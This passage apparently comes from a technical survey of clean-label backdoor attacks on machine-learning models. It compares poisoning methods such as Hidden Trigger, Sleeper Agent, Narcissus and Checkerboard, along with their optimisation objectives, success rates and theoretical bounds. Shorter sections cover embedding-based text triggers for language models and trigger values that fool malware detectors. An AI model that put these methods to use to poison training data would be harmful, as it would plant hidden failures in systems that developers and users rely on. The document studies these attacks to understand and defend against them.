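The method may also work less well on larger images. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, tried it on ten classes of ImageNet photos and got an ASR of 15.03%, despite poisoning 5% of the data, or about half of the target class. But their version was probably weaker than the original, because it computed the adversarial changes with a cruder method and the victim fine-tuned an existing model for only one pass through the data.

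### Imitating a mislabelled picture

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training data altogether. Their attacker has a picture b from the target class and a triggered picture τ(s) from some other class, the source class. A pretrained network turns any picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer assigns a label from those features. Writing φ for the network without that layer, the attacker looks for

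z that minimises ‖φ(z) − φ(τ(s))‖², subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < ε

The subscript ∞ means the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel value. The result z looks like b, so its correct label is the target label, but its features resemble those of a triggered source picture. If the victim trains only the final layer, that layer receives only these features, so z is almost the same to it as a triggered source picture with a false label.

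The attack worked about as well as one with false labels, as it should if this account is right. Saha and colleagues trained two-class models on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The models classified 98.2% of clean test images correctly but only 43.7% of triggered source images. When the attacker openly used patched, mislabelled source images instead, the models classified 42.4% of triggered source images correctly. With 400 poisoned images, that accuracy fell to 21.4% for the hidden attack and 22.3% for the open one.

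The attack depends on the victim using the same φ as the attacker. In another test, Saha and colleagues matched features at an earlier layer. The victim's accuracy on triggered source images was 50.4% after retraining only the final layer, but 64.6% after retraining the last three layers from scratch, so the additional retraining weakened the attack. Retraining changes the features, which partly undoes the match between the two pictures. A victim who trains a whole network from scratch starts with no φ that the attacker could know.

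Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, designed an attack for that victim. It matches gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's parameters, using the technique from *Witches' Brew*. Let g_adv be the average gradient of L(f(τ(x); θ), t) over images x of the source class, and g_train the average gradient of the altered target-class images with their correct label. The attacker adjusts the altered images, within a limit on each pixel, to minimise

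A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The loss inside g_adv is the loss of a triggered source image with the label t, exactly what a dirty-label attacker would put in the training data. Sleeper Agent therefore looks for correctly labelled images that push the model in the direction in which mislabelled ones would have pushed it. As in Hidden Trigger, the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

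The attacker calculates these gradients on a surrogate model, which needs training data from all classes. A surrogate trained on clean data behaves differently from a model learning from poisoned data, so Souri and colleagues retrained theirs on the current poisoned images several times during the attack. With 500 altered CIFAR-10 images, chosen for their large gradients, retraining raised the ASR from 63.49% to 85.27%. With 50 altered images, the ASR was only 24.71%.

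On the full ImageNet collection, the attack altered about 500 images and reached a 44% success rate. Those images were only 0.05% of the training data, but they all came from the target class, and 500 images is more than a third of a typical class. When the victim used an architecture unlike the surrogate's, the CIFAR-10 success rate fell to about 30%. Combining several surrogate architectures, none of them the victim's, raised it to 53.60% on average. Souri and colleagues warn that individual runs ranged from near-total success to very little, depending partly on which two classes were drawn.

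### Why one source class

Both attacks imitate triggered images, and it is much easier to imitate those of a single class. Saha and colleagues tested this with 20 ImageNet classes and 400 poisoned images. The ASR was 69.3% when the trigger only had to work on one chosen source class and 30.7% when it had to work on every class except the target, against 5% for random guessing. They explain that triggered images from many classes vary too much in their features for a small set of altered target-class images to represent them all.

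Sleeper Agent would have to average g_adv over many classes, which would presumably make it harder to match for the same reason. A dirty-label attacker doesn't have this problem and can put the trigger on a few images from every class.

The ASRs of these two attacks therefore count only triggered images from the source class. If the source class is dogs and the target class is cats, an ASR of 85% means that the model classifies 85% of triggered dog images as cats. It doesn't measure the trigger's effect on other classes, such as ships. Turner and colleagues' attack has a harder task, because its trigger must work on all nine non-target classes of CIFAR-10.

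### How well the three attacks compare

Papers that ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10 disagree sharply about them. One is *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Unless the heading states otherwise, each group let every pixel value in the poisoned images change by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Zeng and colleagues, 25 images | Souri and colleagues, 500 images | Yu and colleagues, 500 images | Yu and colleagues, 500 images, each attack's own limits |
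|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 3.21% | 3.66% | 23% | 96% |
| Hidden Trigger | 4.87% | 4.09% | 75% | 95% |
| Sleeper Agent | 6.00% | 80.47% | 61% | 71% |

The pixel limit explains much of the result in the first row. Turner and colleagues designed their attack for a visible patch, which Souri and colleagues had to fade to meet the limit. With the patch at full strength, Yu and colleagues found an ASR of 96%.

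The Hidden Trigger results are harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues report a 75% success rate, while Souri and colleagues found 4.09%, even though Yu and colleagues also applied the pixel limit to the test images, which should have weakened the attack. Yu and colleagues also count test images that already belong to the target class, which can add up to ten percentage points on CIFAR-10. That still leaves most of the gap, and differences in implementation are the most likely cause. It is therefore safer to conclude that all three attacks were weak with 25 images than to rank them by their results with 500.

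### A bound for correctly labelled poison

Yu and colleagues also asked when a clean-label attack is guaranteed to work. Their theory gives one bound for clean inputs and another for triggered ones. Let α be the poisoned share of the target class. With high probability, every network of a given size satisfies

clean test error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error + O(√(mW²D² / (N(1 − α)²)))

plus a smaller term that also shrinks as N grows. The training error is the share of the poisoned training set that the network gets wrong, m is the number of classes, and W and D are the network's width and depth. The proof rests on the fact that the unpoisoned images are still a fair sample of each class, so that ordinary learning theory applies to them. As α grows, fewer such images remain in the target class and the guarantee weakens. The factor in front of the training error is about 4.2 when α is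 10%, 6 when it is 50% and 22 when it is 90%. At 100% there is no guarantee at all.

The bound shows how the risk to clean accuracy depends on α and N, but it is too loose to predict accuracy. For a network 18 layers deep and 512 units wide, trained on CIFAR-10, the expression inside the O is about 130, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

The bound for triggered inputs needs more assumptions, because a clean-label training set contains no triggered images from other classes. Write p(x) = τ(x) − x for the change that the trigger makes to x, F for the network trained on poisoned data and G for one trained on clean data. Yu and colleagues require three conditions:

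- **The trigger hides the natural class.** On average, G gives triggered target-class images a probability of at most ε for their correct label.
- **The trigger looks alike across classes.** For any set of patterns, p(x) falls in that set at most λ times as often for other classes as for the target class. If all images share one pattern, λ is 1.
- **The backdoor responds to the trigger alone.** Poisoning changes the network's score for the target label by about the same amount whether the input is p(x) by itself or the whole triggered image. The average difference is at most κ.

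The error on triggered inputs is then at most of the order of the training loss divided by α, plus terms that vanish as N grows, ε and κ approach 0, and λ approaches 1. The requirement that the trigger hide the natural class is a formal version of Turner and colleagues' idea. The other two conditions address the transfer problem by ensuring that what the network learns from triggered birds also applies to triggered frogs. Dividing by α makes it hard to guarantee that small attacks will succeed. The training loss is multiplied by 10 if the attacker poisons 10% of the target class, and by 250 if the attacker poisons 0.4%.

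An attacker can't check the condition on κ in advance, because it depends on the victim's trained network. Yu and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the condition holds if the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so regular that a very simple classifier can separate images with it from images without it. They acknowledge that the conditions are complicated and that the bounds don't account for how training works.

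Their experiments compare several triggers using two measurable proxies for the conditions. The loss of a network trained on clean data should be high on triggered images, and the loss of a small two-layer network that classifies images as triggered or clean should be low. The attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and the two losses in the table are for a pixel limit of 16.

| Trigger | Clean network's loss | Small network's loss | ASR, limit 16 | ASR, limit 32 |
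|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 99% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 92% |
| A different adversarial pattern for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut pattern | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 93% |
| Adversarial and shortcut patterns combined | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 99% |

At the tighter limit, the patterns that did well on only one measure gave a low ASR, and the combined trigger, which did well on both, gave the highest. This supports the theory's account of what makes a trigger work, but it doesn't test the bound, because the experiment doesn't measure λ or compare the measured error with a calculated bound. The adversarial patterns that differed from image to image still reached 80% ASR at the looser limit, so similarity between triggers is evidently not essential in practice.

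The comparison by Zeng and colleagues also needs qualifying, because the random-noise row shows that an arbitrary pattern reached 99% with correct labels once it was strong enough and the attacker poisoned a tenth of the class.

### Changing only the labels

Some attackers, such as outside workers a company pays to label its pictures, can change labels but not images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study these clean-image backdoors in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. The attacker can't add a patch to the training images, so the trigger must be a feature that some of them already have. The attacker gives those images the target label and, at test time, edits an input to show the same feature.

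False labels make the feature easy to learn, as in any dirty-label attack, but a natural trigger can lower accuracy on ordinary images. Test images come from the same source as training images, so some of them also have the feature, and the model may misclassify them. Suppose the attacker relabels the darkest 5% of the training images. About 5% of ordinary test images will be just as dark, and a model that has learned the rule perfectly will get most of them wrong. An invented patch avoids this problem because ordinary images don't contain it. Xu and colleagues note that the loss of accuracy need not equal the poisoning rate, since it depends on the rule the model actually learns. Across their six datasets, however, earlier methods often lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy to reach an ASR of just 50%.

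An attacker can relabel fewer images by choosing a feature that the model learns from very few examples. Xu and colleagues look for a feature that occurs naturally in the data, separates clearly from everything else and has little to do with the true classes. They train one network, the generator, to edit images and another to recognise whether an edited image has the feature. The attacker uses the second network to rank the real training images from other classes, then relabels those at the top. At test time, the generator adds the feature to new inputs.

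Their analysis gives a simple guarantee:

ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Here δ is the victim model's error on real images of the kind the attacker relabelled, and ε is the total variation distance between those images and the generator's output. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model gives the target label to 98% of such real images and the distance is 0.05, the attack will succeed on at least 93% of triggered inputs. The distance is hard to measure for images, so the formula is mainly useful for explaining what the generator has to achieve.

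Relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class (225 of 45,000) reduced the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by less than one percentage point and gave an ASR between 97.9% and 100% across experiments. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was 92.1% at the same rate but 45.9% at 0.1%. For comparison, Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest images instead of choosing images with the recogniser. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was then 42.9% at a rate of 1% and 11.4% at 0.5%, so most of the improvement depends on finding the right feature.

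The generator needs the true label of each input, which Xu and colleagues always supplied at test time. They did not test what happens when the attacker has to estimate the label. The trigger is also a learned edit of the whole image, which is harder to apply to a physical object than a sticker. The training images are unaltered, but their labels are wrong, so a person comparing the two could still notice the mismatch.

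### Whether correct labels are hard to notice

Papers often describe clean-label attacks as stealthy because checking each image's label reveals nothing wrong, but a reviewer can also compare accuracy across classes. Zeng and colleagues found that the patch attack, the blended-image attack and Turner and colleagues' attack all had to alter about 70% of the target class before their ASR passed 90%. By then, accuracy on clean images from the target class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%.

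The damage occurs because the model learns to rely on the trigger when most training examples of a class carry it, and so recognises the class less often without it. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the class, the model misclassified all the clean ones. When a smaller share is poisoned, overall accuracy can hide the damage, because in a dataset with ten equal classes, a loss of nine points in one class lowers the average by only 0.9 points.

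Altering a large share of a class is also easy to notice if the trigger is visible. In a random sample of 100 images with the target label, an attack that patches 70% of the class and keeps the labels correct would leave about 70 patched images. The dirty-label attack with 25 images, which had an ASR of 88.12%, would leave an average of one such image in every two samples. However, a reviewer who sorts images by loss would probably find the mislabelled images before the correctly labelled ones.

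Accuracy barely falls when attackers alter a smaller share of the images. When Yu and colleagues altered 10% of the target class with their combined trigger, accuracy on that class fell from 94% to 93%. Stealth then depends mostly on whether people can see the changes in individual images. Both Turner and colleagues and Souri and colleagues judged their own images by eye, which is weak evidence. Souri and colleagues cite earlier work in which human inspectors detected poisoned images effectively, so they repeated their attack with half the permitted change per pixel. The ASR fell from 85.27% to 37.32%.

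## Fixed triggers under a distance bound

A cap on the change to each pixel, like the one Souri and colleagues halved, is one of several ways to limit how far a triggered image lies from the original. The choice of distance measure largely determines which triggers count as small. Within a given limit, the simplest attacks add the same pattern δ to every input, so that τ(x) = x + δ. Researchers have drawn δ by hand, computed it with a surrogate model, or derived it from assumptions about what photographs look like.

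### Measuring the size of a trigger

Treat δ as a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Papers usually measure its size with one of these norms:

- The L0 norm is the number of entries that aren't zero.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the list, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, max |δᵢ|.

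A 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels has 3,072 values. One possible trigger shifts all of them by 10/255, or about 0.039. Another is a 3 by 3 pixel patch that moves its 27 values from one end of the scale to the other.

| Trigger | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 10/255 | 3,072 | 2.17 | 0.039 |
| 3 by 3 patch, fully changed | 27 | up to 5.20 | 1 |

The patch is smaller than the full shift in the L0 norm but larger in the L2 and L∞ norms. The L2 comparison depends on the patch's area and the image beneath it. On a mid-grey background, no value can change by more than half the scale, so the patch's L2 norm is at most about 2.60. A single fully changed pixel has an L2 norm of at most 1.73, which is less than the full shift's. An L∞ cap of 10/255 allows the full shift but not the patch, unless the attacker fades the patch to fit the cap, which reduces its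 L2 norm to about 0.20.

All three norms ignore how the changes are arranged. If the attacker darkens half of the values by 10/255 and brightens the other half by the same amount, the norms are the same whichever half is darkened. A uniform brightening, a random speckle and a fine chessboard can have the same size, although they look different and a model may learn one easily and barely learn another.

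An attacker who computes a trigger in small steps can exceed the limit. Projection corrects this by replacing the pattern with the nearest one that meets the limit. For the L∞ norm, the attacker clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, where ε is the limit. For the L2 norm, the attacker scales down the whole pattern until its norm meets the limit. For the L0 norm, the attacker keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, where k is the number of nonzero entries allowed.

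*Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) imposes both the L0 and L∞ limits, so the trigger changes few values and each only slightly. The attacker uses an ordinary pretrained model as the surrogate. *TooBad* (2026) applies the same two limits to attacks on diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. The attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise, and the limits keep the result close to ordinary noise. At each step, the attacker clips the entries to the L∞ cap, then keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. Setting an entry to zero can't push it past the cap, so the final pattern meets both limits.

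Clipping also keeps the finished image within the valid range from 0 to 1. A pure white pixel can't become brighter, so adding 10/255 has no effect on it, while subtracting 10/255 has its full effect. The same δ therefore alters each picture slightly differently, but never by more than the cap.

### Stronger at test time than in training

A distance bound usually applies only to the training images. At test time the attacker can use a stronger version of the trigger, as Chen and colleagues did in 2017. Zeng and colleagues limit their pattern to 16/255 in the training images and triple it to 48/255 at test time. They argue that test inputs receive less scrutiny because they arrive online and the system has to respond in real time. This argument is reasonable for an automated system, but less so where a person sees each input, such as an identity check with a human reviewer.

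Researchers long assumed that attacks work best when the test trigger exactly matches the training trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that attacks with a fixed trigger were vulnerable to changes in its appearance or location at test time. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied only the trigger's strength. They trained a model at each of several strengths and tested every model at all of them, for seven attacks and four image datasets. The results below are some of theirs for CIFAR-10, where the trigger is a sinusoid, a wave of light and dark bands. Strengths are on the 0–255 scale, and a model with no backdoor would score about 10%.

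| Strength in training | ASR at test strength 10 | ASR at test strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.10% | 12.68% |
| 10 | 66.28% | 96.51% |
| 20 | 19.77% | 96.52% |

The model trained at strength 10 responded to the strength-20 trigger as reliably as the model trained at strength 20 did, but the model trained at strength 20 mostly ignored the strength-10 trigger. The model trained at strength 4 barely learned the trigger, and a stronger trigger at test time did not compensate. This asymmetry favours an attacker who hides a weak trigger in the training data and uses a stronger one later, provided that the weak one is strong enough for the model to learn.

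Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern with physical objects. Stickers and translucent plastic sheets set off the backdoor when they were larger or more opaque than the digital trigger in the training data, and failed when they were smaller or fainter. But enlarging a patch can also weaken the attack. In a test on a model that sorted celebrity faces into eight classes by attributes such as smiling, a picture of a bomb had an ASR of 99.79% at its training width of 8 pixels, but only 34.11% at 24 pixels. The rate for a model without a backdoor was about 28%. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. Making a faint wave stronger preserves its shape at every pixel, but enlarging a patch changes the content in most places.

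A trigger's strength at test time can matter more than the training bound that papers usually quote. In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues altered 20 CIFAR-10 training images at a strength of 4/255. The ASR was 37.47% when the test trigger had the same strength and 95.92% when it was 10/255. Training and testing at 10/255 gave 95.72%, so using fainter triggers in training did not lower the ASR in this case. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, doubling the test strength of a trigger trained at 12/255 raised the ASR from 50.34% to 89.21%.

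### Patterns chosen by hand

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, picked their patterns by considering what the pictures in each dataset look like. For the handwritten digits of MNIST they used a ramp, which gets gradually brighter from left to right:

v(i, j) = jΔ/m

Here i and j are a pixel's row and column, m is the number of columns, and Δ is the strength. MNIST digits sit on an almost uniform dark background. A gradual change in that background is hard for a person to see but easy for a network to detect.

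The ramp did not suit traffic signs, because a network has trouble finding it among the complicated textures of real photographs. For these pictures, Barni and colleagues switched to a sinusoid:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where f is the number of waves across the picture. They added it to all three colour channels, and describe the result as almost, though not perfectly, invisible.

The attackers left the labels correct. They wanted the network to predict the target label whenever the pattern was present, but still to recognize pictures of the target class without it. The share of poisoned pictures therefore had to be large enough for the network to learn the pattern, but small enough that it did not come to depend on it.

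The digit experiments used four target digits and a ramp of strength 30 on the 0–255 scale. With 20% of the target digit's images poisoned and the same ramp strength at test time, the ASR ranged from 23% to 77%, depending on the digit. Poisoning 40% raised the range to 69–91%, and doubling the test strength raised it further, to 86–99%. Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97%. The attack weakened quickly when fewer than 20% of the class's images (roughly 1,200) were poisoned.

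The traffic-sign results were less convincing. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, and the ASR for four target signs ranged from 26% to 73% at the weakest test strength they report and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. These figures are averages over only the seven source classes, out of 15, on which the attack worked best, so the rate over all classes must have been lower. Poisoning a larger share of the target class didn't help much. Barni and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the pattern but changed its classification only when the pattern was strong. They left the search for a better pattern to future work.

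The sinusoidal trigger has since become a standard baseline, and it still works if the attacker can alter enough images. Yang and colleagues list an attack success rate of 92.5% for it with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but found a rate of only 0.36% with 20 images and a tighter distance bound.

### Patterns computed for the target class

An attacker with a suitable model can compute a trigger pattern instead of guessing one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes two early attacks of this kind, TrojanNN and LatentBackdoor. Both maximize the trigger's effect on selected neurons, so the attacker needs less training data to plant it.

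*Narcissus*, by Zeng and colleagues, applies a related idea to correctly labelled poison. They argue that earlier clean-label attacks needed so many samples because their triggers were arbitrary. A square patch has nothing to do with birds, so a model needs many examples before it associates the two. Narcissus looks for a pattern that already resembles the target class as a model represents it:

δ* = the δ that minimises Σ L(f_s(x + δ), t), summed over all x in D_t, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

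Here D_t is the attacker's set of target-class images, and f_s is a surrogate model trained on related public images from other classes and then briefly on D_t. Starting from a blank pattern, the attacker repeatedly changes δ to lower the average loss, clipping δ to the limit each time. Finally, the attacker adds the finished pattern to a few randomly chosen target-class images.

Minimising this loss makes the surrogate more confident about images that already belong to the target class. If that class is "bird", Narcissus starts with bird images and pushes them further into the class. An ordinary adversarial attack might instead push a frog image over the nearest boundary into "bird", and the position of that boundary depends on both classes and on the particular model. Zeng and colleagues say that the inward direction Narcissus uses depends mainly on where the target-class examples cluster,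 which an attacker can learn from those examples alone. If so, a pattern computed on one model should also work on another.

Across every combination of three surrogate and three victim architectures, the ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82.05% to 100%. Using the same architecture for both didn't always give the highest ASR. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't require a surrogate that closely matches the victim, although all three architectures were convolutional networks.

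The apparent contradiction with Turner and colleagues, who maximise the loss on target-class images, comes from a difference in triggers. Their arbitrary patch has to compete with the bird's natural features, whereas the Narcissus pattern is made of features that help to identify the class, so it doesn't have to displace the natural ones as much. In support of this, Zeng and colleagues report that a defence meant to make the model forget the trigger also began to remove recognisable features of the training classes, and clean accuracy fell.

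Zeng and colleagues obtained their most striking result on PubFig, which contains photographs of 83 public figures. Altering three of its 12,454 training images gave an attack success rate of 99.89%. If the target person had an average number of pictures, those three were about 2% of them. An attack that faintly blended an image into the same number of samples and gave them false labels reached only 30.17%. They suggest that because faces are so alike, it is easier to find a pattern that indicates one person without resembling the others. The PubFig images are also larger than those in the other datasets, which leaves more room for a pattern.

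On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 varied classes, the attack altered 50 images, a tenth of the target class. It had an attack success rate of 85.81%, while no other attack tested exceeded 4%. Clean accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's on both datasets.

All these figures depend on tripling the trigger's strength at test time, so they aren't comparable with results from tests that keep the trigger at its training strength. Yang and colleagues obtained far lower scores from Narcissus on CIFAR-10. The tripling doesn't explain the lead over the other clean-label attacks, because most of them used a fully visible patch at test time.

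### A pattern derived from image smoothness

*Checkerboard* uses no surrogate, and its attacker chooses the trigger before seeing any training image. The natural content of poisoned images varies while the trigger stays the same, so Yang and colleagues look for a pattern whose effect is large compared with the natural differences between images.

To express this mathematically, imagine a collection of clean images and a second collection in which every image has the pattern αδ added, where α is the strength. A simple way to tell the collections apart is to compute a weighted sum wᵀx of each image's values and compare the results. The Fisher discriminant ratio measures how well this works. It is the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the sum of the two variances:

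F(w) = (mean of wᵀ(x + αδ) − mean of wᵀx)² / (Var(wᵀ(x + αδ)) + Var(wᵀx))

Adding a fixed pattern moves the average image by αδ but doesn't change how the images vary around it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. Both variances are then equal to wᵀΣw, and

F(w) = α²(wᵀδ)² / (2wᵀΣw)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights that separate the collections best are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting them gives

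max F = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

For a fixed strength, the attacker should therefore make δᵀΣ⁻¹δ as large as possible. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions in which natural images vary least. Suppose the overall brightness of images has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the contrast between neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 0.02. A shift of 0.04 is then 0.2 standard deviations in brightness, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation, but 2 standard deviations in contrast. The formula squares these numbers, so the shift in contrast counts 100 times as much as the shift in brightness.

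Wang and colleagues' theorem also favours the direction of least variation, but it concerns the errors of a model trained on false labels. Yang and colleagues use separability as a stand-in for attack success and apply it to correctly labelled images.

The hand-picked patterns fit this explanation fairly well. The background of an MNIST digit hardly varies from image to image, so a ramp stands out. Gradual changes in brightness are common in photographs, which makes a ramp harder to pick out.

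An attacker without data can't calculate Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace it with assumptions. They first require the pattern to be the same in all three colour channels. Without this restriction, the formula might favour unusual colour combinations that are statistically distinctive but that different networks don't reliably use. They then assume that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Writing g for the single-channel pattern, with every entry between −1 and 1, they approximate the objective by

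λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Two entries differ by at most 2, so each squared difference is at most 4, and each gᵢ² is at most 1. A chessboard pattern of alternating pixels reaches all these maximums at once, and the only other pattern that does is the same chessboard with light and dark exchanged. The values of λ and β don't affect which patterns are optimal, so the attacker doesn't need data to estimate them.

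A 32 by 32 grid has 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the chessboard scores 7,936λ + 1,024β. Shifting every pixel by the same amount scores only 1,024β, even though this pattern has the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms as the chessboard.

### Which patterns a model learns

The derivation identifies the most separable pattern under these assumptions, but it doesn't show that a model will learn it. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing eight patterns on CIFAR-10. In each test, they altered 20 images and used a strength of 10/255 for both training and testing. They found two of the patterns by numerical search, using the actual covariance of all 50,000 training images, once allowing the pattern to vary between colour channels and once keeping it the same in every channel.

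The middle column below gives the share of neighbouring pairs with opposite signs, which follows from the layout of the grid. This share determines the pattern's score under the smoothness assumption.

| Pattern | Opposite neighbours | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of varying strength | n/a | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 50% | 4.15% |
| Numerical search, colours free | n/a | 10.23% |
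| Chessboard of 2 by 2 blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 50% | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 50% | 84.01% |
| Numerical search, same in all channels | n/a | 93.48% |
| Chessboard of single pixels | 100% | 95.72% |

All the patterns except the noise of varying strength change each value by exactly 10/255 before clipping to the valid range. These seven patterns therefore have the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms, but their success rates range from 4.15% to 95.72%. A distance bound is evidently a poor guide to how easily a model will learn a pattern.

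The pixel chessboard had the highest success rate, as expected from the theory, but the theory doesn't explain how the other triggers ranked. Horizontal and vertical stripes have the same score under the smoothness assumption, yet their success rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. Random light and dark pixels have about the same score as the stripes but almost never worked. Regular patterns may be easier for networks to learn than random ones because convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture, but the Fisher ratio doesn't include this effect.

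The gap is larger in the numerical searches. When the pattern could differ between colour channels, a search that optimised the original objective, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, using real data in place of assumptions, found a pattern with a success rate of only 10.23%. Requiring the same pattern in every channel raised the rate to 93.48%. Most of the success therefore comes from that restriction, which is based on a separate argument about which features networks use reliably, not on the Fisher ratio. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the search stops at any pattern that no single change can improve, and inverting an estimated covariance matrix magnifies its errors.

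Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their derivation. It compares clean images with a collection in which every image carries the trigger, whereas the victim trains on a mixture with only 20 triggered images. It also ignores clipping to the valid range, although clipping makes the exact best pattern depend on the images. They show that the chessboard remains optimal with clipping, but they assume that clipping affects all positions in the same way. The result also depends on the choice of neighbours, since stripes score higher than the chessboard if diagonal neighbours count for more than about half as much as the others.

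The comparison of patterns covers one dataset, one target class and one poison budget, but the chessboard also worked in broader tests. Its ASR ranged from 90.35% to 96.78% across all ten CIFAR-10 target classes and was 100% for all eight classes of the celebrity-face dataset.

The pixel chessboard's reliance on the finest detail in the image is also a weakness. Image compression discards such detail to save space because people hardly notice it. When Yang and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality levels from 50 to 85, the trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell below 1%. Compression doesn't protect against backdoors in general, because many triggers have a coarser structure.

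Yang and colleagues prepared an attack with the chessboard or the sinusoid in less than a tenth of a second, while attacks that rely heavily on optimisation generally took between a thousand and a hundred thousand seconds. With 520 altered images from the ImageNet subset and equal strength in training and testing, they measured an ASR of 0.11% for the sinusoid, 10.25% for Narcissus and 83.76% for the chessboard. They ran the rival methods themselves, outside those methods' original settings, so the size of the chessboard's lead is less certain than its own ASR.

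### When pixel norms mean little

A norm is a useful limit only if small values correspond to changes that people would overlook, which is often untrue even for images. If an attacker warps a picture so that a sharp black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, the pixel values along the edge change by the full range. The L∞ norm of the change is then 1, its maximum, although hardly anyone would notice. For triggers that distort the image, Lin and colleagues therefore define strength by how similar the original and distorted images are on standard perceptual measures.

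Semantic edits change what a picture shows while keeping it realistic. Adding glasses to a person, for example, changes many pixels substantially without making the photograph look damaged. An attack called BAAT uses a pretrained image editor to add such attributes. Yang and colleagues tested it with the same numbers of altered images as their own attack. Its ASR was 93.40% on the ImageNet subset, above the chessboard's 83.76%, but only 34.99% on CIFAR-10. They list BAAT separately because it has no L∞ limit, and its poisoned images differ much more from the originals. Their claim to have the most effective attack therefore covers only norm-bounded attacks.

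An attacker can also add the trigger to an image's latent representation, the compressed code that an image generator turns into pixels, instead of to the pixels themselves. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) does this with Stable Diffusion, targeting developers who enlarge their training sets with generated images. A small change to the code can affect pixels all over the image, so a limit on changes to the code doesn't translate directly into a limit on changes to the pixels.

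A word is either in a text or not, so a text trigger can't be strengthened gradually the way an image trigger can by brightening every pixel. Lin and colleagues tested an attack that works around this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The attacker picks a point between the embedding of a hidden trigger word and that of a word that a language model rates as natural in the sentence. The position of this point sets the trigger's strength, and the attacker puts a real word with a nearby embedding into the text. The strength can therefore change only in jumps from one word to another. Lin and colleagues report that their findings about training and test strength still held, but a nearby embedding doesn't guarantee that the sentence reads well or keeps its meaning.

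For computer code, the natural limit is on how much the trigger changes the program's behaviour. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a trigger made of dead code, instructions that never affect the program's result. An attacker could insert many lines of it without changing the program's behaviour, while changing a single character elsewhere might stop the program from running.

Malware detectors raise a similar problem. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that describe each Windows program by more than 2,000 numerical features. A trigger is a set of features with a fixed value for each. The attacker writes these values into the records of some harmless programs, which keep their correct label, "benign". If the attack works, the detector later labels malware benign when it has the same values. The L2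 distance between two such records has little meaning when one feature is a count and another a size in bytes. The trigger must instead use values that a working program could have. Utomo and colleagues therefore used only features that an attacker could plausibly alter, 17 of 2,381 in one dataset and 19 of 2,568 in the other.

They kept the features fixed, poisoned 1% of the training data, and compared strategies for choosing the features' values. They also measured how much of the poison Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, could find. The results below are for randomly chosen benign programs from the 2018 and 2024 editions of EMBER, a collection of malware and benign software.

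| Trigger values | ASR, 2018 | Poison found, 2018 | ASR, 2024 | Poison found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 77.71% | 100% | 15.74% | 100% |
| Values that occur together in benign programs | 46.87% | 0.08% | 7.24% | 1.23% |
| Values from typical benign programs | 5.81% | 0.04% | 2.67% | 0.00% |

The rare values resemble the low-variance directions in images, because ordinary data rarely contain them and a model can easily learn what they signify. Their rarity also makes them easy for an outlier detector to find. The ASR of 77.71% applies only if the defender trains without screening the data, since Isolation Forest would have removed every poisoned record. Typical values were nearly undetectable, but they barely worked as triggers.

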